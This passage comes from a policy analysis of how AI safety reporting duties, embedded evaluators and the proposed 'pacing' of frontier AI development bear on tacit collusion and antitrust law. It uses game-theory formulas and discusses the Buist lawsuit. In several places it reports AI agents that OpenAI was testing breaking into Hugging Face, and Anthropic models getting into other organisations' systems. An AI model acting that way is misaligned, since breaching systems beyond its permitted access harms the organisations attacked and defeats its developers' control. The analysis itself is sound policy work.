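These duties could soon change. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) describes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. California went further on 18 November 2026, recommending safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

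Congress has passed no equivalent law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan proposed in November to let states keep any rules that protect the public better than the federal ones. Lau and colleagues add that her rewrite would reportedly require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. This information would be among the most useful to a rival because it bears directly on how soon the next model will arrive.

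### European duties

The EU's AI Act requires some information much earlier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after learning that it will. This is a tenth of the American threshold, and the developer may reach it months before release. The Commission publishes a list of these models but must protect confidential business information. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the computing power and time used for training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They publish only a summary of their training data.

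A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, fills in the details for the most powerful models. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework within five working days of confirming it, and normally a report on each model by the time they release it. They report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish summaries of the frameworks and model reports only where this helps assess or reduce risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

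In its framework, the developer must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. It can base this estimate partly on forecasts produced jointly with other developers. This provision is the closest the rules come to encouraging competitors to discuss their future products.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these steps as voluntary and warns that evaluators may have conflicts of interest.

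Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was starting to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic will show evaluators information about its computing and training, which it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

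The last four columns of the next table show whether each disclosure would help a rival detect a change in a developer's behaviour.

| Item | Recipient | Delay | Price cut | Faster release | Larger training run | Cut in safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State safety frameworks | Public | 30 days after a material change | No | No | No | Yes |
| State transparency reports | Public | At or before release | No | Barely | Barely | Partly |
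| State summaries of risks from internal use | State agency | Usually three months | No | If leaked | If leaked | If leaked |
| State incident reports | State agency | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | No | If leaked | If leaked | If leaked |
| State yearly incident reports | Legislature and governor | Up to a year or more | No | No | No | Barely |
| Illinois audits | Auditor; redacted report to the public | Yearly; publication within 30 days | No | No | No | Yes |
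| EU notice of a large training run | European Commission | Two weeks | No | If leaked | If leaked | No |
| EU technical documentation | AI Office | On request | No | No | If leaked | No |
| EU code's frameworks and model reports | AI Office; some summaries to the public | Five working days for frameworks; usually by release for model reports | No | If leaked | If leaked | Partly |
| Embedded evaluations | Evaluator; findings to the public | During development | No | If leaked | If leaked | Yes |

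### Prices and release dates

The claim that safety reports help developers collude is weakest for prices. Rivals can already see list prices, and safety-reporting duties don't require a developer to disclose a secret discount it gives a bank.

Rivals also learn little about releases from public reports, because a transparency report usually appears with the model, when they can buy access and test it themselves. They could learn more from an incident. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that about 95 per cent of the roughly 1,200 agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and that OpenAI afterwards paused work on its next Astra model. Rivals therefore learned that OpenAI had a capable unreleased model and that its schedule had slipped.

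That information was also valuable to the public, because customers and other companies needed to know that an AI developer had lost control of its agents. A regulator could have described the attack and its causes without saying how long OpenAI would delay its next model, but OpenAI could hardly have explained its response without mentioning the pause.

### Training runs

Early disclosure could help collusion most when it reveals training runs. Suppose several developers share a market and tacitly keep their training runs small. One then secretly trains a much larger model, which takes the whole market until the others finish equally large ones. If training takes nine months and the others learn of the run only when the model comes out, the deviating developer has a nine-month lead. If a public notice reveals the run one month after it starts, the others can begin at once and cut the lead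 to one month.

The earlier formula for slow retaliation applies here. With n developers and a lead of L months, the restraint lasts only if

δᴸ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

At ordinary interest rates, patient developers could tolerate even a nine-month lead. But if there is also an even chance each year that a breakthrough or a new competitor ends the arrangement, the effective discount factor is much lower. With interest at 10 per cent a year, it is 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.45 a year, which is 0.94 a month.

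| Number of developers | Longest lead at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 months |
| 3 | 6.2 months |
| 4 | 4.4 months |
| 5 | 3.4 months |

Two developers could therefore sustain the restraint without any notice of training runs, but groups of three, four or five would need it. Notice after one month would be enough, and so would a public report every three months. A government that issued more licences to prevent this restraint could undo the benefit by announcing training runs as they began.

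The example exaggerates the danger, because a larger model would rarely take every customer. Rivals also already know something about each other's training plans. Securities filings and press reports reveal large computing contracts, although they don't show how a developer will split the capacity between training and serving customers.

A published figure for computing power would also be hard to interpret. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several choices that change the total, such as whether to count failed runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. It cites estimates that post-training, which refines a model after its first large stage of training, takes 10 to 20 per cent of the total. A developer that left out post-training could therefore report 100 units for a run that used 125, the same figure as a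 developer that counted everything in a run of 100.

Computing power is also an imperfect guide to a model's strength. OpenAI's o1 was much better at mathematics and coding than earlier models because of new training methods and more computing time per question, rather than a massive training run. A developer could obey an unspoken limit on the size of training runs and still overtake its rivals.

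The American state laws do not require developers to publish how much computing power they used. The EU collects this figure, but rivals would see it only through a leak or an overly detailed public list. For now, the risk of disclosure to rivals comes mainly from proposals to publish more and from the people who handle confidential reports.

### Safety effort

Public reports reveal more about safety effort than about anything else developers might collude on. A developer that wanted to drop an expensive test required by its framework would have to publish and explain the change. If it dropped the test without changing the framework, an auditor might find out. Rivals would otherwise struggle to learn that the test had been dropped, because customers usually can't tell how carefully a company tested a model.

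The penalties for breaking these rules are too small to make every report trustworthy. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the companies that face the heaviest duties. A developer determined to hide weaker testing might risk the fine. Illinois also caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, but its audits should make its reports more reliable than California's.

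A rival that discovered a cut in safety effort could make the same cut, which would harm the public, or advertise its own better testing to win customers. The more profitable response depends largely on whether customers read the reports and care about the difference.

Suppose a developer has 50 customers and earns 40 from each. Weakening its safeguards would save it 4 per customer. If nobody notices, its profit rises from 2,000 to 2,200. If a public report leads five customers to leave, it earns 44 from each of the remaining 45, or 1,980, so the prospect of losing customers is enough to deter the cut without any retaliation from rivals. If fewer than five would leave, the report alone would not deter it.

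Promoting competition is a good reason to publish safety information, even when rivals will read it. The California Legislature listed competition among the expected benefits of transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the template shared by the three state laws as a de facto national standard. A shared template should make it easier for large customers to compare developers.

### What delay and redaction can achieve

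Reports also arrive too late to help with much of what AI developers compete on. The top model on Epoch AI's index typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so a three-month-old report on its abilities is little help to a rival setting next week's price. The same report can still inform decisions about training, because three months is short compared with a training run, as the example above shows.

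Developers can redact trade secrets, which should keep most of their plans out of public reports. But because redaction is optional, it does not protect customers from developers that want to signal to one another. A developer that hoped its rivals would slow down could publish its planned release date in its framework and hint that it might change the date if they did not slow down. Eight US airlines once used the last ticket dates of their fares in much the same way.

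Safety reports describe risks and usually leave out commercial strategy. But a report on a model's dangerous abilities can also reveal commercially useful ones, because a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is probably also good at programming. The report might be rivals' only evidence of this until the model is on sale and they can test it themselves.

### One evaluator inside two rivals

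Because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, information could pass between the two companies through METR without any arrangement between them. Holland & Knight point out that a company can admit evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks, but those supervisors are public employees, while private evaluators depend on the companies for access and may also do other business with them.

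Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

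An evaluator could pass on sensitive information without meaning to. If METR told OpenAI that the testing at OpenAI was lighter than at other companies, OpenAI might guess that the comparison was with Anthropic. An evaluator that suddenly moved staff to one developer could also reveal that the developer was close to a release. Nothing suggests that METR has done either, and its reputation would suffer badly if a developer thought it had.

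People also change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, advises California on how to carry out its law. It discloses that one of its writers now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers at OpenAI. This shows how few people have the expertise to work on these questions, and is not evidence of wrongdoing. A regulator could require a waiting period before its staff joined a developer, but this might make recruiting harder.

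### Designing reports that help rivals less

American antitrust agencies offer little current guidance. According to AI Central, they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and took comments on new ones until May 2026, but have not issued a replacement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more useful. Like the economists' advice, they treat recent, company-specific and forward-looking information as the riskiest to exchange. They treat information as less risky if customers can get it as easily as competitors can. Competitors can also break the rules by passing information through a third party. When a law requires them to share information, they should share only what it requires.

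Confidential filing is the simplest way to apply these principles. The regulator would receive the size of a training run, the abilities of unreleased models and the expected release dates, while the public would receive the safety framework and test results. But independent researchers then can't check whether the regulator has missed something. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a partial answer. Evaluators would test a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on whether they held. An evaluator could confirm, for example, that a developer monitored all internal use of its strongest model, without revealing the model's purpose or release date.

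For training runs, publication could wait until the developer released the model. In the example, that would leave the full nine-month lead, so three or more developers still couldn't sustain the restraint. But the public would learn of some dangers only after they had arisen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release. Regulators and evaluators therefore need the information during training. If they find a danger that other developers could also face, they should warn those developers at once without revealing the schedule.

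Combining developers' figures, like combining sales figures into industry totals, hides little from rivals when there are only two or three licensees. But it would stop customers from learning which developer had been careless and avoiding that developer. Publishing technical figures as broad ranges would often work better. A regulator could state that a training run used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, which would hide a doubling in most cases. But outside researchers would then have less warning that a developer was scaling up quickly.

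A regulator should also keep plans for specific future models out of public reports, even if a developer wants to include them. Letting developers redact such plans is not enough, for the reason already given. Hospitals, power companies and software firms would then have less time to prepare for models with new hacking abilities. The regulator could warn them that such a model was likely within the year, without naming the developer. With only two or three licensees, though, rivals might still guess which one it was.

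According to *Trust but Verify*, California's early choices about how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident information will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The purpose of each disclosure is a good guide to how much detail to publish. A customer choosing a model needs to know which safety tests a developer ran and the results, but rarely needs the exact size of the training run. A regulator that published both would help the developer's rivals more than its customers.

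An evaluator that works for several developers needs a separate team for each one, with no access to the other teams' files. The European guidelines recommend a similar arrangement, known as a clean team, when companies must handle a competitor's sensitive information. Illinois could check whether its auditors keep their teams separate, because each audit report must list the people who worked on it. The state's audit rules bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but don't stop one auditor from working for several developers.

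Completely separating a shared evaluator's teams would waste much of what it learns. METR helped document the Hugging Face attack and is now investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems. People who have studied both are more likely to notice a common cause. A compromise would keep the teams apart while models are in development and let a small group compare incidents once each investigation is over. That group would need to see how the safeguards failed, but not either company's training plans or release dates.

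## Coordination on the pace of development and on safety

AI developers could collude on the pace of research as well as on prices. In 2003, Ivaldi and colleagues judged collusion on research "very unlikely". Research is slow and uncertain, and a firm can rarely see what its rivals' laboratories are doing, so it would struggle to notice if one of them broke a tacit agreement. In September 2026, however, the heads of several leading AI developers publicly supported slowing development, and four of their customers sued.

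Developers could tacitly slow their research or limit their safety effort to what the law requires. They could also openly make a pacing agreement, a commitment to slow capability development together. An open agreement can include inspections, whereas companies that collude tacitly have to rely on what they can find out themselves.

### What makes research easier to monitor

According to Holland & Knight, Dario Amodei has suggested that developers could coordinate on how much computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, and how far they use AI to improve AI. An inspector could measure how much computing power a developer used fairly easily, because training a frontier model takes large data centres, which leave evidence in chip orders, electricity use and computing logs. Checking the other two would probably require someone inside the company who could read its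 code and talk to its staff.

Inspection also helps rivals distinguish cheating from luck. Suppose a developer keeping to an understanding has a 10 per cent chance of an unusually large advance in any quarter, while one secretly doing extra research has a 40 per cent chance. If rivals initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer is cheating, they should raise that estimate to 50 per cent after it makes such an advance. Retaliating would then be as likely to punish good luck as cheating.

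Now suppose an evaluator inside the company catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of honest developers. An accusation would raise the rivals' estimate of the probability that the developer cheated to 96 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a report on what a developer did is much better evidence of cheating than the quality of its next model.

Published capability thresholds also help define what counts as going slowly. Holland & Knight give the example of a model that can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate. Its developer would then have to obtain specified safety certifications before developing or deploying it further. Such a threshold gives every developer the same stopping point, provided they all measure the ability the same way.

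Together, these tools solve much of the monitoring problem in an open agreement. They help less with tacit collusion, because computing logs and evaluators' files are confidential and public reports reveal little beyond safety effort.

### A lead that rivals never close

Retaliation is harder to arrange than monitoring. A seller that cuts its price loses its advantage once its rivals respond, but a developer that secretly races ahead might gain a lead that the others never close, especially if it uses its new model to build the next one sooner.

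Suppose that n developers split a profit of 100 equally each period while they all hold back. One of them breaks the understanding and takes the whole 100 for one period. After that, there is a probability p that it keeps the whole market permanently. Otherwise its rivals catch up, and competition wipes out everyone's profit. Each developer holds back if

(100/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 100 + p × 100δ / (1 − δ),

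which gives

δ* = (1 − 1/n) / (1 − p).

A period here is the time rivals need to catch up. The last column assumes a period of one year and an interest rate of 10 per cent.

| Number of developers | δ* if p = 0 | δ* if p = 10% | δ* if p = 25% | Highest p at which restraint can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 45.0% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | no collusion | 17.5% |
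| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | no collusion | 12.0% |

If p is 1/n or more, no amount of patience can sustain tacit restraint on speed. Such restraint is therefore least likely when developers believe that one of them could soon pull permanently ahead, which is also when a slowdown might matter most for safety. Issuing more licences makes restraint even less likely. The calculation leaves out the danger of the race itself, which could lead a developer to hold back even without fear of retaliation.

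### Doing no more than the law requires

Weak safety testing is not in itself a sign of collusion. If customers can't tell how carefully a company tests its models, each company saves money by doing the minimum, whatever its rivals do. Tacit collusion on safety is possible only if a company could profit from testing more carefully.

Suppose two developers each earn 50 a year while running only the tests the law requires. Either one could spend 4 a year on better tests and win business worth 10, which would raise its profit to 56. If the other matched it a year later, both would have their old customers back and earn 46. A developer that breaks a tacit understanding to run only the required tests therefore gains 6 once and loses 4 in every later year, so the understanding can last if δ is at least 0.6. Because the other developer retaliates by improving its own tests, the public benefits when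 the understanding fails.

A legal minimum also gives companies an obvious level to settle on. The German car groups Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler explicitly agreed on such a level for technology that cleans diesel exhaust. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total for the collusion. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

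The technology sprays a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A car with a larger tank can use more fluid before the driver has to refill it. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes, how far a car should travel between refills, and how much fluid it would use on average. The Commission concluded that the companies could have cleaned exhaust better than the law required but had avoided competing to do so. The case was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests.

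The companies avoided the obstacles that Ivaldi and colleagues had described. They could check on each other without watching laboratories, because anyone can measure a tank, and they knew what their rivals considered acceptable because their engineers met regularly. The case therefore shows that firms can collude on technical progress for years when they talk to each other, but it does not show that they can do so tacitly.

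It was also the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, so the Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent. It did not object to the companies' joint work on a standard filler opening for the tank. Engineers can therefore work together lawfully on one part of a product and collude on another.

The same distinction would apply to developers that meet to write safety standards. They could agree that everyone will run at least a certain test, which leaves each free to do more and advertise it, but if they agree that nobody will go beyond that test, they are doing what the carmakers did. A pacing agreement sets a minimum for safety but also a maximum for capability, which deprives customers of a better product.

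In 1969 the US Justice Department brought a similar case, accusing the four largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial.

### From the July letter to the September essay

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counts 1,224 signatories and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

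The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools were meant to slow development if necessary. In the statement, no company promised to slow down.

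Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that he had become convinced that preventing risks would require slower progress in capabilities as well as more spending on safety. He expected that progress would still seem fast. His first step was to bring evaluators into the companies. In the second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on development, which raises the antitrust problem. The last step was coordination with non-democratic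 countries.

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wanted the government to mediate talks between developers or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But he considered regulation the most effective way to slow development, because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes that passage but opposes his plan.

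Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied within hours. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that they endorsed "variations" of the proposal, so the four may not all have had the same thing in mind.

Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI could start "the work of providing this confidence" without new laws or antitrust relief, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He did not mention slowing down in that statement, and he could also have meant a plan to let in evaluators. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

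Neither the American nor the Chinese government supported the plan. President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, objected that a safety framework without China is "not quite global". An agreement among American developers would therefore have lacked either government's support and left Chinese developers free to catch up.

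By November Amodei was concentrating more on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI laws and lists steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models that month, and several list prices had fallen since the summer. This is some evidence against an effective joint slowdown, but the companies might have released even better models without one.

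Falling prices are also weak evidence that firms are competing in other ways. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model by Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak in which firms collude to build little capacity. When demand turns out to be weak, collusion on price may break down for a while, but the firms can still hold back on capacity later. AI developers could in principle compete hard on the price of existing models while limiting their investment in the next ones.

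### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They are asking for an injunction and triple damages on behalf of paying subscribers across the country, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

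The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown makes a paid subscription less valuable. They accept that development needs to slow and do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, but they argue that companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's responsibility for its own conduct with collective restraint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

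The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also use the companies' discussion of a waiver as evidence against them, arguing that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they needed permission and that Altman's reply shows they went ahead without it.

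That inference is weak on its own, since a company that wanted to obey the law would also ask for permission first. Altman's statement helps the plaintiffs only if the work he had in mind included a joint limit on development. Lehane's remark may matter more, because it refers to work the companies had already done together. It could be central to the case if they had been discussing the size of future training runs, but it would help the plaintiffs little if they had only been comparing safety tests.

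The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. Subscribers received better models during the autumn, so the court would have to estimate how much better those models would have been without an agreement. A pause by one company would not be enough to prove an agreement, because OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own safety problems that could explain a delay.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. That ruling concerned who would be in the case and did not address whether the companies had made an agreement.

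### What antitrust law reaches

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. If every developer delayed its next model because it expected the others to do the same, without communicating about it, customers could lose as much as they would from a cartel, but no developer would have broken section 1. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Regional phone companies had stayed out of one another's territories, and customers accused them of agreeing to do so. The court dismissed the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out.

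But companies can form an agreement without meeting or signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to restrict cheap showings of their films. Each letter named all eight recipients. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the request, but the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had agreed, because each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan needed their cooperation. This precedent could help the plaintiffs in *Buist*. However, the distributors changed their contracts as the chain had asked, whereas the AI companies' public replies committed them to little that anyone could check.

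The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, explained on a conference call with investors how a price war with its only rival could end. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the law that the FTC used.

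If the developers did agree, the legality of their agreement would depend largely on how a court classified it. Courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever its effects (per se illegality). When a restraint is part of a legitimate joint project, they usually weigh its benefits to competition against its harms (the rule of reason). Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save a pacing agreement that a court classifies as per se illegal.

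Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, because the law does not let competitors defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers would do better to argue that their agreement made AI services more useful or more widely available.

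European law also prohibits agreements, as the carmakers' case shows, but merger control lets the European Commission act before any collusion begins. In 2002, a European court overturned the Airtours decision and set out three conditions for predicting that tacit collusion would last. Firms must be able to see quickly and accurately enough whether the others are keeping to the common policy. They must have a reason to keep to it themselves, usually fear of retaliation. And customers, competitors outside the group and possible entrants must be unable to undermine it.

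A few licensed AI developers could meet all three conditions for tacit collusion on list prices, which are public and quick to change, if the licence requirement kept most entrants out. They would be less likely to meet the conditions for collusion on the speed of research, because rivals learn of a training run late, retaliation may fail if the leader stays ahead, and Chinese developers could keep improving their models.

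Ivaldi and colleagues suggest asking whether a merger would make collusion significantly easier, since they consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to predict whether collusion would happen. The Commission does not have to prove that it would. The answer can depend on more than the number of firms. Suppose three equal sellers have a unit cost of $4 and customers will pay up to $10. The sellers can sustain collusion if their discount factor is at least 0.67. If two of them merge and reduce their cost to $2, the two remaining sellers still need 0.67 to collude while sharing the market equally. If they can shift some sales to the lower-cost seller, the threshold falls to 0.57, so the merger makes collusion easier.

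Merger control would not protect a licensing regime from every loss of competition. If four licensees became three because one lost its licence, there would be no merger to review. If the remaining three colluded tacitly, antitrust officials would have no agreement to prosecute under section 1. A licensing authority that relied on rivalry would therefore have to decide, before issuing the first licence, how many independent licensees it needed, and ask the Airtours questions again whenever a licensee was about to leave.

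### Whether developers should get an exemption

The economic case for coordination is that it could increase the supply of AI services over time. Suppose a racing industry produces 100 units a year, with a 10 per cent chance each year of a disaster that shuts it down permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected output is worth about 526 units today. If a pacing agreement reduced yearly output to 90 and the risk to 2 per cent, that value would be about 763. These figures count only the services that customers would lose, and a catastrophe could do far more harm.

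The result depends on how large the risk is. If the yearly risk from racing were 1 per cent, the industry's output would be worth about 917, and even an agreement that eliminated the risk would reduce that to 900. The companies asking for permission to coordinate would also be the main source of evidence about the risk, and they would profit from a slowdown if it let them spend less and charge more. A court or an agency would therefore need an independent estimate before it accepted this argument.

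The plaintiffs in Buist emphasise the immediate loss to customers, who pay for services they expect to keep improving. Their argument is strongest against a limit on capability that would prevent no particular harm. It is weaker against a delay to fix a known flaw, since a subscriber gains little from a model that breaks into other companies' systems. But each developer can delay for that reason on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

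Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they also propose a way to organise safety talks until the government takes the lead. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel, which is much the same objection Gans made to licences. An exemption could add to the incumbents' advantage. If three established developers jointly chose the tests that every model had to pass, they might choose tests that suited their own methods, and a newcomer would have no say.

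That is a good reason to distrust rules written by the leading companies, but it does not show that competition alone would keep AI safe. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic would be slowing the race while winning it. But he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse, and he describes the present race among a few unrestrained companies as a recipe for the worst outcomes. He wants public regulation to change those incentives.

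Narrower measures could protect much of the cooperation that developers need. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires American courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages for projects that register with the government. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. It suits developers that jointly fund safeguards research much better than developers that agree to do less research. The firm advises companies to invest together in safety but set their development schedules independently.

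Developers can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. A favourable answer would reassure them about a government challenge, but it would not stop customers from suing, as the plaintiffs in Buist have done. Only legislation could give reliable protection against private lawsuits. Congress could limit that protection to exchanges of information about dangerous flaws, testing methods and security incidents, and could exclude exchanges about prices, release dates and the size of training runs.

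Amodei's request for a waiver to hold "certain kinds of safety conversations" sounds almost as narrow. But Miller describes it as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which goes well beyond sharing test methods. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, groups of four sellers charged far more once they could talk freely. Having an official present and a fixed agenda might prevent much of that harm, but a waiver with neither would be a serious risk if there were only a few licensees.

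Guidance and safe harbours would not be enough if safety required every developer to slow down. But a licensing authority could impose a limit on all licensees, so they would not need to agree on one. It could base the limit on independent evidence, bind companies that would have refused to cooperate, and lift the limit once safeguards had improved. Developers could still lobby for it openly, since American antitrust law generally protects joint requests to the government. Such a limit would not bind foreign developers, and it would require a government willing to impose it, which the United States did not have in September 2026.

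## Calculating how many licences rivalry needs

A licensing authority could try to calculate how many developers would make tacit collusion on price impossible. Ivaldi and colleagues give separate formulas for growth, innovation and entry. All three factors change what a seller expects to lose when its rivals retaliate, so they can be combined with the number of firms. The combination below is an illustration, not an established result.

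### The combined formula

Suppose that n sellers of an identical product split a profit of 100 equally this period. The market grows at a rate g each period, and in each period there is a probability ρ that a breakthrough ends the arrangement. Each unit of this period's profit then stands for an expected profit next period worth

x = δ(1 + g)(1 − ρ)

today. In each later period there is also a probability μ that a newcomer sells at cost for one period and leaves the others with nothing. A seller that holds the price earns 100/n now and expects (100/n)(1 − μ)(x + x² + …) later. If x is below 1, the sum in the last brackets is x / (1 − x). Undercutting brings in 100 once, so the seller holds the price if

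100/n + (100/n)(1 − μ) × x / (1 − x) ≥ 100.

Multiplying both sides by n(1 − x)/100 gives 1 − μx ≥ n(1 − x). Collusion can therefore last only if

n ≤ (1 − μx) / (1 − x).

The next table assumes that sellers respond to one another once a quarter and that the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, which makes δ about 0.976. The other figures are also per quarter.

| Chance of displacement (ρ) | Growth (g) | Chance of entry (μ) | Most firms that could collude | Fewest licences that would rule it out |
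|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 43 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.3 | 4 | 5 |

A ρ of 0.1 a quarter means a 34 per cent chance of displacement within a year, and a ρ of 0.3 means a 76 per cent chance. Growth of 20 per cent a quarter slightly more than doubles the market each year. If the market grew that fast while ρ was only 0.1, x would be above 1 and the formula would put no limit on the number of firms. No market can grow like that forever, so the formula is useless as a guide when growth is that fast.

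A licensing regime could itself change the number of developers needed to rule out collusion. Suppose that ρ and μ are both 0.3 before licensing, so three developers are enough. If the licence requirement keeps newcomers out, the authority needs four. If it lets newcomers in but slows development so much that ρ drops to 0.1, the authority needs seven. If it keeps newcomers out and also slows development that much, the authority needs nine. In this example, slowing displacement raises the number much more than blocking entry does.

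The lower numbers also depend on a high chance of displacement, but losing the lead has not driven any leading AI developer out of the market so far. A ρ of 0.1 or less is therefore more plausible than 0.3. At that level, eight or more developers could collude if they were patient and could see one another's prices.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

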